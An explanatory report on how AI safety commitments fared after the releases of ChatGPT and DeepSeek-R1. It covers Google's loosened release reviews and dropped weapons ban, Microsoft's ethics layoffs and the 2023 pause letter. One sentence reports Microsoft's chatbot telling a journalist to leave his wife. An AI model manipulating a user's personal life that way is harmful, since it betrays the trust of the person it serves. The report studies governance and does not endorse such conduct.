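# What Happened to AI Safety Commitments after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

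## What ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 changed, and how to judge a promise

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to do something, or not to do something, to make AI development less harmful. For example, a company may promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, or never to build weapons. Some commitments are legally binding, but most depend on the goodwill of whoever made them.

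OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Each release surprised competitors with a rival's advance and gave them a reason to hurry, which put AI safety commitments under strain. Companies and governments had weakened many of their promises by mid-2026, but legislators turned some into law, and in the autumn of 2026 leading companies made new promises to slow down.

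### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT answers typed questions in ordinary language and can follow a conversation from one question to the next. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. The developer then trains the model further to give useful replies. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions, and offered it free as a "research preview" to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. The technique already existed, but the conversational format was new, and so was opening the model to the public, who did part of the testing.

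ChatGPT had 1 million users within five days of its launch (Fortune, 2023). *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported a UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its estimate on an outside firm's web-traffic data, not OpenAI's own count, but later figures leave little doubt about the scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

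New investment and rival products followed within weeks. Microsoft announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and in February Microsoft's own chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife (Murray, 2023). On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. OpenAI had finished training it the previous August, so GPT-4 was not a reaction to ChatGPT's success, though to the public the two looked like a single acceleration. Later that month an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

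### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it works through the problem at length in writing, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. OpenAI had introduced this type of model in late 2024 with o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how R1 was trained. The researchers started with an existing DeepSeek language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The training procedure scored every attempt, compared it with the average of its group, and adjusted the model to make above-average attempts more likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human-written worked solutions, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero also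 mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, the researchers added readable examples and training on general tasks.

On the day it released R1, DeepSeek (2025) advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The claim was fair for mathematics but less so elsewhere. R1 narrowly beat o1 on two mathematics tests, scoring 79.8% to 79.2% on the AIME and 97.3% to 96.4% on MATH-500. It trailed on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%), and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). The research group Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks with results for both models. It suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, because laboratories tend to publish comparisons that flatter them. The models differed far more in price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments these models write in), while OpenAI charged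 $60.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that training produces, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Anyone with enough hardware can use them to run the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the company kept back the training data, so *open-weight* is a more exact term than DeepSeek's own "fully open-source". For safety, this distinction matters less than the publication of the weights. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and DeepSeek's researchers concede in their paper that further training by users could undo the model's protections. Users had downloaded R1 from the platform Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

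The reported cost of training caused the most surprise and confusion. Two figures circulate, for different stages of training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for the base model, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The second figure, $294,000, covers the 147,000 chip-hours used to turn the base model into R1. DeepSeek disclosed it only in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper; CTV News reported that the January version did not contain it. Together the two come to about $5.9 million.

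Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI checked the larger figure against the model's design. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in a training run at six times the model's active parameters times the fragments of text it is trained on. For V3 that means 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴, which DeepSeek's chips could plausibly have carried out in the stated time. The figures are therefore credible, but they cover only the final training runs, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips, and leave out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and overheads. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined three AI companies, among them the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took less than half of each company's computing budget for research and development. If DeepSeek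 resembled them, computing alone cost it more than twice the headline figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training its foundational model cost "much more" than $100 million, but he gave no breakdown, so the popular comparison between the two companies is loose.

On Monday 27 January 2025 the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, fell by nearly 17%. Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Nusca (2025) wrote in Fortune that no company in US history had lost so much in one day. R1 had by then been public for a week and its base model for a month, and Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024. The sudden change on 27 January was in people's beliefs about the gap between Chinese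 and American companies.

### A release on inauguration day

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office for the second time. Within hours, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform the previous summer, so R1 cannot have caused it. Most later changes are harder to attribute to one cause. A company that softened a safety rule in February 2025 had just gained a cheap and capable rival and come under a new government that disliked AI regulation. Either could explain the decision, so the date alone doesn't identify the cause.

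Sometimes there is better evidence of what caused a change than its date. If the change was drafted or promised in a campaign before 20 January, R1 is less likely to have caused it. The same is true if a company made the change before the market fell. What leaders said about R1 at the time is also some evidence, though a rival's success is a convenient reason to give for a decision already made. Identifying the cause is less difficult for ChatGPT, because its release did not coincide with a change of government in Washington.

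### Who can change a promise

Commitments differ in who can undo them. A *company rule* is a commitment that a company writes for itself. Its management can change the rule at any time, and outsiders can seldom force the company to follow it. Many of the newer rules apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

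The most elaborate company rules are safety frameworks. These published documents set out how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. They usually contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. One threshold might be the point at which a model could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. To learn whether a company followed its framework, outsiders mostly rely on the system card (some companies call it a model card), in which the company itself reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

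In a *joint pledge to a government*, several companies sign the same promises. No company can change the text alone, but any of them can stop following it because the government cannot penalize them. An *intergovernmental declaration* is similar, but governments sign it, at a summit. It creates no legal duty unless they make it a treaty. A later government that dislikes the text usually ignores it or declines to sign the next declaration, and seldom withdraws the signature.

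Regulators and courts can enforce a *law*, including with fines, and only a legislature can amend or repeal it. In the European Union, both the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change. An American executive order is weaker than a law. It directs federal agencies and can impose duties on companies where an existing statute allows, but the president who signed it or any successor can quickly cancel it.

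The main promises and rules in the United States and Europe on the two dates were these:

| Kind | 30 November 2022 | 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule | Google's AI Principles, with a ban on weapons work (2018); OpenAI's Charter (2018) | The same two, plus OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research (2023) and safety frameworks at Anthropic (2023), OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) |
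| Joint pledge to a government | None | White House pledges (2023); Seoul commitments (2024) |
| Intergovernmental declaration | OECD AI Principles (2019) | The same, plus the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Declaration (2024) |
| Law or executive order | None on frontier models; the EU's AI Act was still a proposal | The AI Act, in force but with no duties yet applying; Biden's executive order, until Trump revoked it that day |

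A simple comparison of the two shocks is misleading because few safety commitments existed when ChatGPT appeared. Most of the promises in the right-hand column came later, partly because ChatGPT had alarmed people. By the time R1 arrived, there were many commitments that could be broken, nearly all of them voluntary. DeepSeek had signed neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments, so companies that had signed could now point to a capable competitor that had not.

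### Held, bent, revised or repealed

The phrase "the company broke its promise" can describe several different events. Suppose an invented company, Northlight, promises in its safety framework to give outside experts four weeks to test every new model before release. A rival then releases a better model, and Northlight's customers begin to leave.

If Northlight gives the experts their four weeks anyway, the promise *held*, meaning the text stayed in force and the company followed it when that was hard to do. If the four weeks remain in the framework but the experts get five days, the promise *bent*. If Northlight publishes a new version that allows one week and explains why, it has *openly revised* the promise. If it replaces "four weeks" with "adequate time" on its website without telling anyone, and a reader notices only by comparing the page with an archived copy, it has *quietly revised*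 the promise. If it announces that it no longer promises outside testing at all, it has *repealed* the promise. A successor can also repeal a commitment, as when a new president cancels a predecessor's order.

The first category excludes easy cases by requiring that keeping the promise put the company at a disadvantage. If Northlight had faced no rival and been in no hurry, an observer would have learned almost nothing from its four weeks of testing about how reliable the promise was. A revised promise can also leave the public safer than one that is kept, as when a company openly changes its rule for a good reason. Northlight, for example, might drop the four weeks because continuous testing throughout training catches more. The verdict therefore covers only what happened to the promise, and whether the new rule is better is a separate judgement.

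Several safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its rules if a rival acts without comparable safeguards. A company that invokes the clause on its stated terms has not broken its promise, however much it weakens its protections. In that case, the decision to examine is the company's choice to include the clause.

Revisions to a promise are easier to detect than bending. Anyone can compare two versions of a web page, so even unannounced revisions tend to come to light. When a company bends a promise without changing its text, outsiders learn of it when the company discloses a shortened test in a system card, or when an employee or a tester talks to the press. Some cases of bending have therefore probably gone unreported, and a promise with unchanged text and no reported lapses may have held, or its lapses may have gone unnoticed.

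A proposal that nobody accepted belongs in none of these categories, and neither does a bill that a legislature votes down. The laboratories that kept training larger models after the open letter of March 2023 broke no promise, because they had never agreed to pause. Such a proposal succeeds if someone with the power to act adopts it, then or later, and fails if no one does.

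## Google's release reviews and its ban on weapons work

Before ChatGPT, Google had promised to test its AI for safety and not to build AI weapons. ChatGPT's release put the safety checks under pressure within weeks. Google deleted the weapons ban from its published principles on 4 February 2025, fifteen days after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

### The AI Principles of 2018

Google made both promises after a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the company's part in it. Dozens resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published its AI Principles.

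Google set seven objectives, among them that AI should avoid unfair bias and "be built and tested for safety". It then listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it)
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people
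- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The ban on weapons was the firmest of the four. The rule on overall harm required only that Google weigh costs and benefits, and the rule on surveillance depended on norms that countries dispute, as Google conceded in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Even with the weapons ban, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. By April 2024 it had added a warning to its principles page that "this list may evolve". But Google had introduced the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, so employees and outsiders could fairly treat them as a commitment.

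Google set up a three-level review process to apply the principles. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or non-approval, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. In the first six months, Google carried out more than 100 reviews and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. In 2022, it withheld its image generator, Imagen, from the public because of concerns about social bias. LaMDA, a conversational language model, went through eleven reviews while Google opened a limited version to outsiders.

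But most product teams could choose whether to have a review. Google said a team "can request" one. Employees told Bloomberg that reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023).

Google also had commercial reasons to be careful. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer did harm. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper on large language models, argued that the company had simply lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. Her comments appear in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023, reprinted from The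 Washington Post). If she is right, Google's restraint before ChatGPT is weak evidence that its reviews could stop a product the company badly wanted to release.

### The code red and the release of Bard

TechYes (2022) reported that in mid-December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, were still telling staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". The policy changed before Christmas. Pichai declared a "code red" and ordered a range of AI products at once. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who decided the hardest cases. In a recording the newspaper reviewed, Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, told her staff what Walker had said to the council: "This is the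 company priority", followed by "Let's get in line."

The newspaper also saw a slide presentation on the new plans and described it in a January 2023 article, which Khaleej Times republished. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year. A fast-track procedure, the "Green Lane," would push reviewers to approve AI products sooner. Development teams would conduct some reviews themselves, and the company would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a planned chatbot in its search engine. For other products, it no longer aimed to prevent toxic or dangerous output, only to curb it.

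Gennai told her team in December how this affected the scores Google used to judge whether a product was ready. Products still needed 100% on child safety. They might no longer need 99% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough to launch.

Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, was the first big test. Employees who tried it before release found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. One called it "a pathological liar". In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the release. Gennai removed that recommendation and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to The New York Times for an article that Communications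 Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai disputes part of this account. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and senior leaders then chose a limited release with safeguards. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. That is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier practice. The company had listed non-approval as a possible result of a review, and LaMDA had gone through its eleven reviews even though Google offered it in an app for experiments.

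As a precaution, Google invited 10,000 outside testers, had about 80,000 employees try Bard, and at first admitted only people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong" in a memo quoted by Fortune (2023). Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors.

Google weakened its safety testing in 2023 without changing the wording of its promise to test. It lowered its own standards to catch up with a rival, and a manager, Gennai, removed her reviewers' advice against launching Bard. On a strict reading, Google arguably still kept the promise, which set no pass mark. This account relies on press reports of internal decisions. The recording and the slides are strong evidence of a general loosening. The evidence on Bard comes mainly from unnamed employees, although Gennai confirms that she changed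 the assessment.

In 2021, Google pledged to double its AI ethics team. It said in 2022 that more than 200 employees worked full-time on responsible AI, and in January 2023 it laid off at least three people from the team working on responsible AI, including the team's head of governance. Without a comparable count from 2021, these figures don't show whether Google kept the pledge.

An anonymous former employee later claimed that the reviews had also shifted from assessing harm to users to assessing risk to Google's business, in a Fox News Digital interview reposted by Mammoth Times. The claim comes from this one person, who dates the change to the team's move into the compliance and the trust and safety departments. Google's 2022 report already mentions the move into compliance, so ChatGPT may not have caused the change.

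Google's reviews are now more systematic, on paper, than they were before ChatGPT. Google (2026) reports that a forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, must approve each model's release, and that all application launches go through risk reviews. Meanwhile, the competitive pressure has shifted from Google to OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reported that in December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3.

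### Speed at Microsoft

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, released its own chatbot in the Bing search engine six weeks before Google released Bard. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to release a product wins in the long run just because it started first. Five current and former employees told The New York Times, which saw the email, that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its rules on responsible AI. Ethics specialists working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used, despite Microsoft's principle of transparency. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the data.

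In mid-March Microsoft laid off what remained of Ethics and Society, a team that had helped product managers build products responsibly. An executive had assured its members in December that their work was vital. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had begun pressing every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, after seeing OpenAI's newest model. Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups that October, a month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT probably sped up a change that was already under way. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on AI ethics. Closing the team broke no known promise, but Microsoft may not have fully followed its transparency principle, if the employees' account is right.

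### The end of the weapons ban

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and four bans with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The old text and Google's *Our AI Principles* compare as follows:

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
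| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep to those principles |
| Risk of harm | Proceed only if benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Testing | AI should be "built and tested for safety" | "Rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" |

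Google therefore kept the general duties to test products and weigh their risks almost unchanged, but dropped the outright prohibitions. That makes it harder for outsiders to argue that a particular product should not exist, because almost any product can be compatible with "appropriate" oversight.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in the Google post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common rules. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, said that "democracies should lead", and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Manyika had put less weight on competition in 2023, when he told TIME that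 "the only race here is to get it right".

The argument about democracies supports a narrower change than the one Google made. To help democracies defend themselves, Google could have kept its ban on weapons work and added an exception for their armed forces. Its new principles do not distinguish between democracies and other customers.

The post also does not mention the deleted bans. Bloomberg noticed the removal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, and the list had still been on the site a week earlier. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American rights group,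 accused Google of breaking its promise and objected to the vague language that replaced it.

Google quietly revised its bans on weapons and surveillance. It announced new principles, explained them, and left the 2018 text online with a note pointing to the update, but it didn't say in the announcement that the bans no longer applied. Unlike the conclusion about the release reviews, this one doesn't rely on inside sources.

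Google's reasons for the change are less clear. It acted eight days after Nvidia's share price fell, and its post cited global competition, which fits the alarm over DeepSeek, though the post does not name the company. In Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), AFP drew a connection to Pichai's attendance at Trump's inauguration two weeks before the change. But Google released the new principles with an annual report and a revised version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, and preparing all three probably took longer than eight days.

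### Google's military work in 2026

In late April 2026 Google gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the deal extended a $200 million contract for unclassified systems, and the military uses its classified networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight companies, including Google. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* recounts that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company insisted on contractual limits, so Google knew that refusing might have serious consequences.

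The 2018 ban might not have prevented this deal. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. Google could have argued that it was selling a tool for office work and analysis, while critics could have replied that using Gemini to choose targets is such an implementation.

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones but withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contest would have been much harder to reconcile with the text of the old ban. A review could evidently still stop a weapons project a year after Google dropped the ban, though management was now free to decide otherwise next time.

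More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They wrote in a letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google answered that it still opposed using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Outsiders can hardly check whether such oversight exists. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue even to read the Pentagon's contracts with Google and three other AI companies.

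Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside Google DeepMind and then left, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". His claim is true only of the 2025 version, which was still in force when the tracking site ConductAtlas captured it on 24 September 2026. A Google director had also left by mid-June, and in October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The BBC found several more people at Google DeepMind who had resigned or were about to. A staff revolt made Google give up its Maven contract in 2018, but Fortune (2026) observed that Google's leaders did not give way this time.

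## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories had never agreed to pause, and they ignored the letter. Politicians took more notice of it, but its effect on them is easy to overstate.

### What the institute asked for

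The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several other non-profits and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories did not help draft it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

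The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, laboratories could continue other research and keep selling existing products.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile speed up their own work. The institute wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

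The institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of their computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now." OpenAI's statement was the closest thing to an earlier commitment, but OpenAI had set no date or condition and said only that such steps "may" be important.

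More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the first day, and 27,565 had by 5 May. Besides Bengio and Russell, they included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at DeepMind. Communications of the ACM noted that Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai did not sign. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed, but the pause would have had little effect on him because his company had no model near GPT-4's level.

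Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Critics also pointed to the institute's funding. The Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor, having given about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

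### Whether anyone crossed the line

The institute did not define "more powerful" than GPT-4 in the letter. Three days later it suggested using training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, as a proxy. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had withheld the model's size and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Other companies therefore could not know exactly how much compute would put a model over the limit.

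Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware OpenAI used and the length of the training run. Its estimates for GPT-4 and some later models are:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Calculations in training | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
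| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

The six months from the letter's date ended on 22 September 2023. OpenAI seems to have trained nothing clearly above the letter's threshold in that time. At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman said of training GPT-5, "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months. OpenAI did not announce that it was training GPT-4's successor until May 2024 (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). GPT-4 Turbo is slightly above GPT-4 in the table, but both estimates are too rough for the difference to be meaningful.

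OpenAI was not delaying GPT-5 to oblige the institute. Altman called the letter "sort of silly" because an earlier version had claimed that GPT-5 was already in training. He added that the letter "totally left out" the safety problems of other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 (AIwire, 2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, suspected a commercial reason for the delay. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, he guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that a full training run was too expensive to risk.

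Google probably did train a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months. At its developer conference in May, Google (2023) described its next model, Gemini, as "still in training". The table *Compute-intensive models* dates the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to 6 December, eleven weeks after the six months ended. Google didn't specify in May which version it was training, and Epoch AI rates its compute figures for both Gemini and GPT-4 as low-precision. But a training run of this size takes months, and Ultra's estimated compute is more than twice GPT-4's, which leaves some room for error.

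Much of the visible race during the six months involved models below the letter's threshold. Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* recounts that Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2 in that period. Neither appears on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about half of GPT-4's total. The pause would probably have permitted both, since it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

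The pause would also have allowed Musk to build up his new company. He founded X.AI on 9 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the letter appeared, according to a state filing reported by IndustryWeek. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that by mid-April he had bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build his own language model. The letter didn't rule this out, since his company was starting from nothing and needed well over a year to reach GPT-4's compute. But Musk was asking the leading company to pause while he prepared to compete with it. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

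The letter defined its pause by GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, which left OpenAI's rivals free to catch up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (Spinellis) made this complaint and noted that many signatories worked for organisations that stood to gain. The limit also depended on details of GPT-4 that OpenAI kept secret, and it would go out of date as developers learned to train capable models with less compute. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with roughly a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so even a permanent limit at GPT-4's level would not have stopped R1. A published compute threshold would have solved only the secrecy problem. Governments later chose that approach. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) points out that both Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act tie reporting duties to compute thresholds.

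### The objections of 2023

The letter's most obvious gap was verification. The day after publication, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) noted that the institute had not explained how anyone would check that laboratories had stopped. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent.

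The Future of Life Institute answered that very few companies could train such models and that computing power can be measured. A future inspection system could reasonably be based on those facts, but none existed in the spring of 2023, so a pause would have depended on trusting the companies. A year later, Rahman and colleagues still could not determine how many large models the laboratories had trained but not announced.

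Critics also doubted that six months would achieve much. The institute conceded that new laws and regulators would "undoubtedly take longer", but hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them. It asked the laboratories for rules that would make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, yet it also wrote that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control these systems, and it did not explain how six months would change that. Its only test for ending the pause was confidence that the effects of AI would be positive and the risks manageable. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023.

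A third worry was that careful developers would pause while careless ones continued. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system. Later evidence supports the first point about China. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4, a Chinese model from January 2024, used only a little over half of GPT-4's compute, and DeepSeek's base model came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. The reply is much less convincing for American companies, because Google exceeded GPT-4's compute within nine months. OpenAI would have had good reason to fear losing its lead if it paused and Google did not.

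The sharpest criticism came from researchers who wanted more regulation of AI. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors objected to the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The four thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted attention on existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They proposed making companies disclose their training data and model designs and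 answer for what their products do.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University made a similar argument in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises the product it attacks, because the institute had accepted OpenAI's account of GPT-4's performance on human exams. They also thought the institute treated AI too much like nuclear weapons. Language models are far cheaper to build, the knowledge needed to build them is widespread, and a small model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate each use of AI under product-safety and consumer-protection law.

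The institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them. Its lobbying record supports this, but a pause on future models would not have helped an artist whose work was already in a training set. The critics were right about that, and R1's downloadable weights support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about containment. The charge of hype has held up less well. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and people who expected that in 2023 were not exaggerating, even if one objects to the phrase "digital minds".

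### The letter's effect on politics

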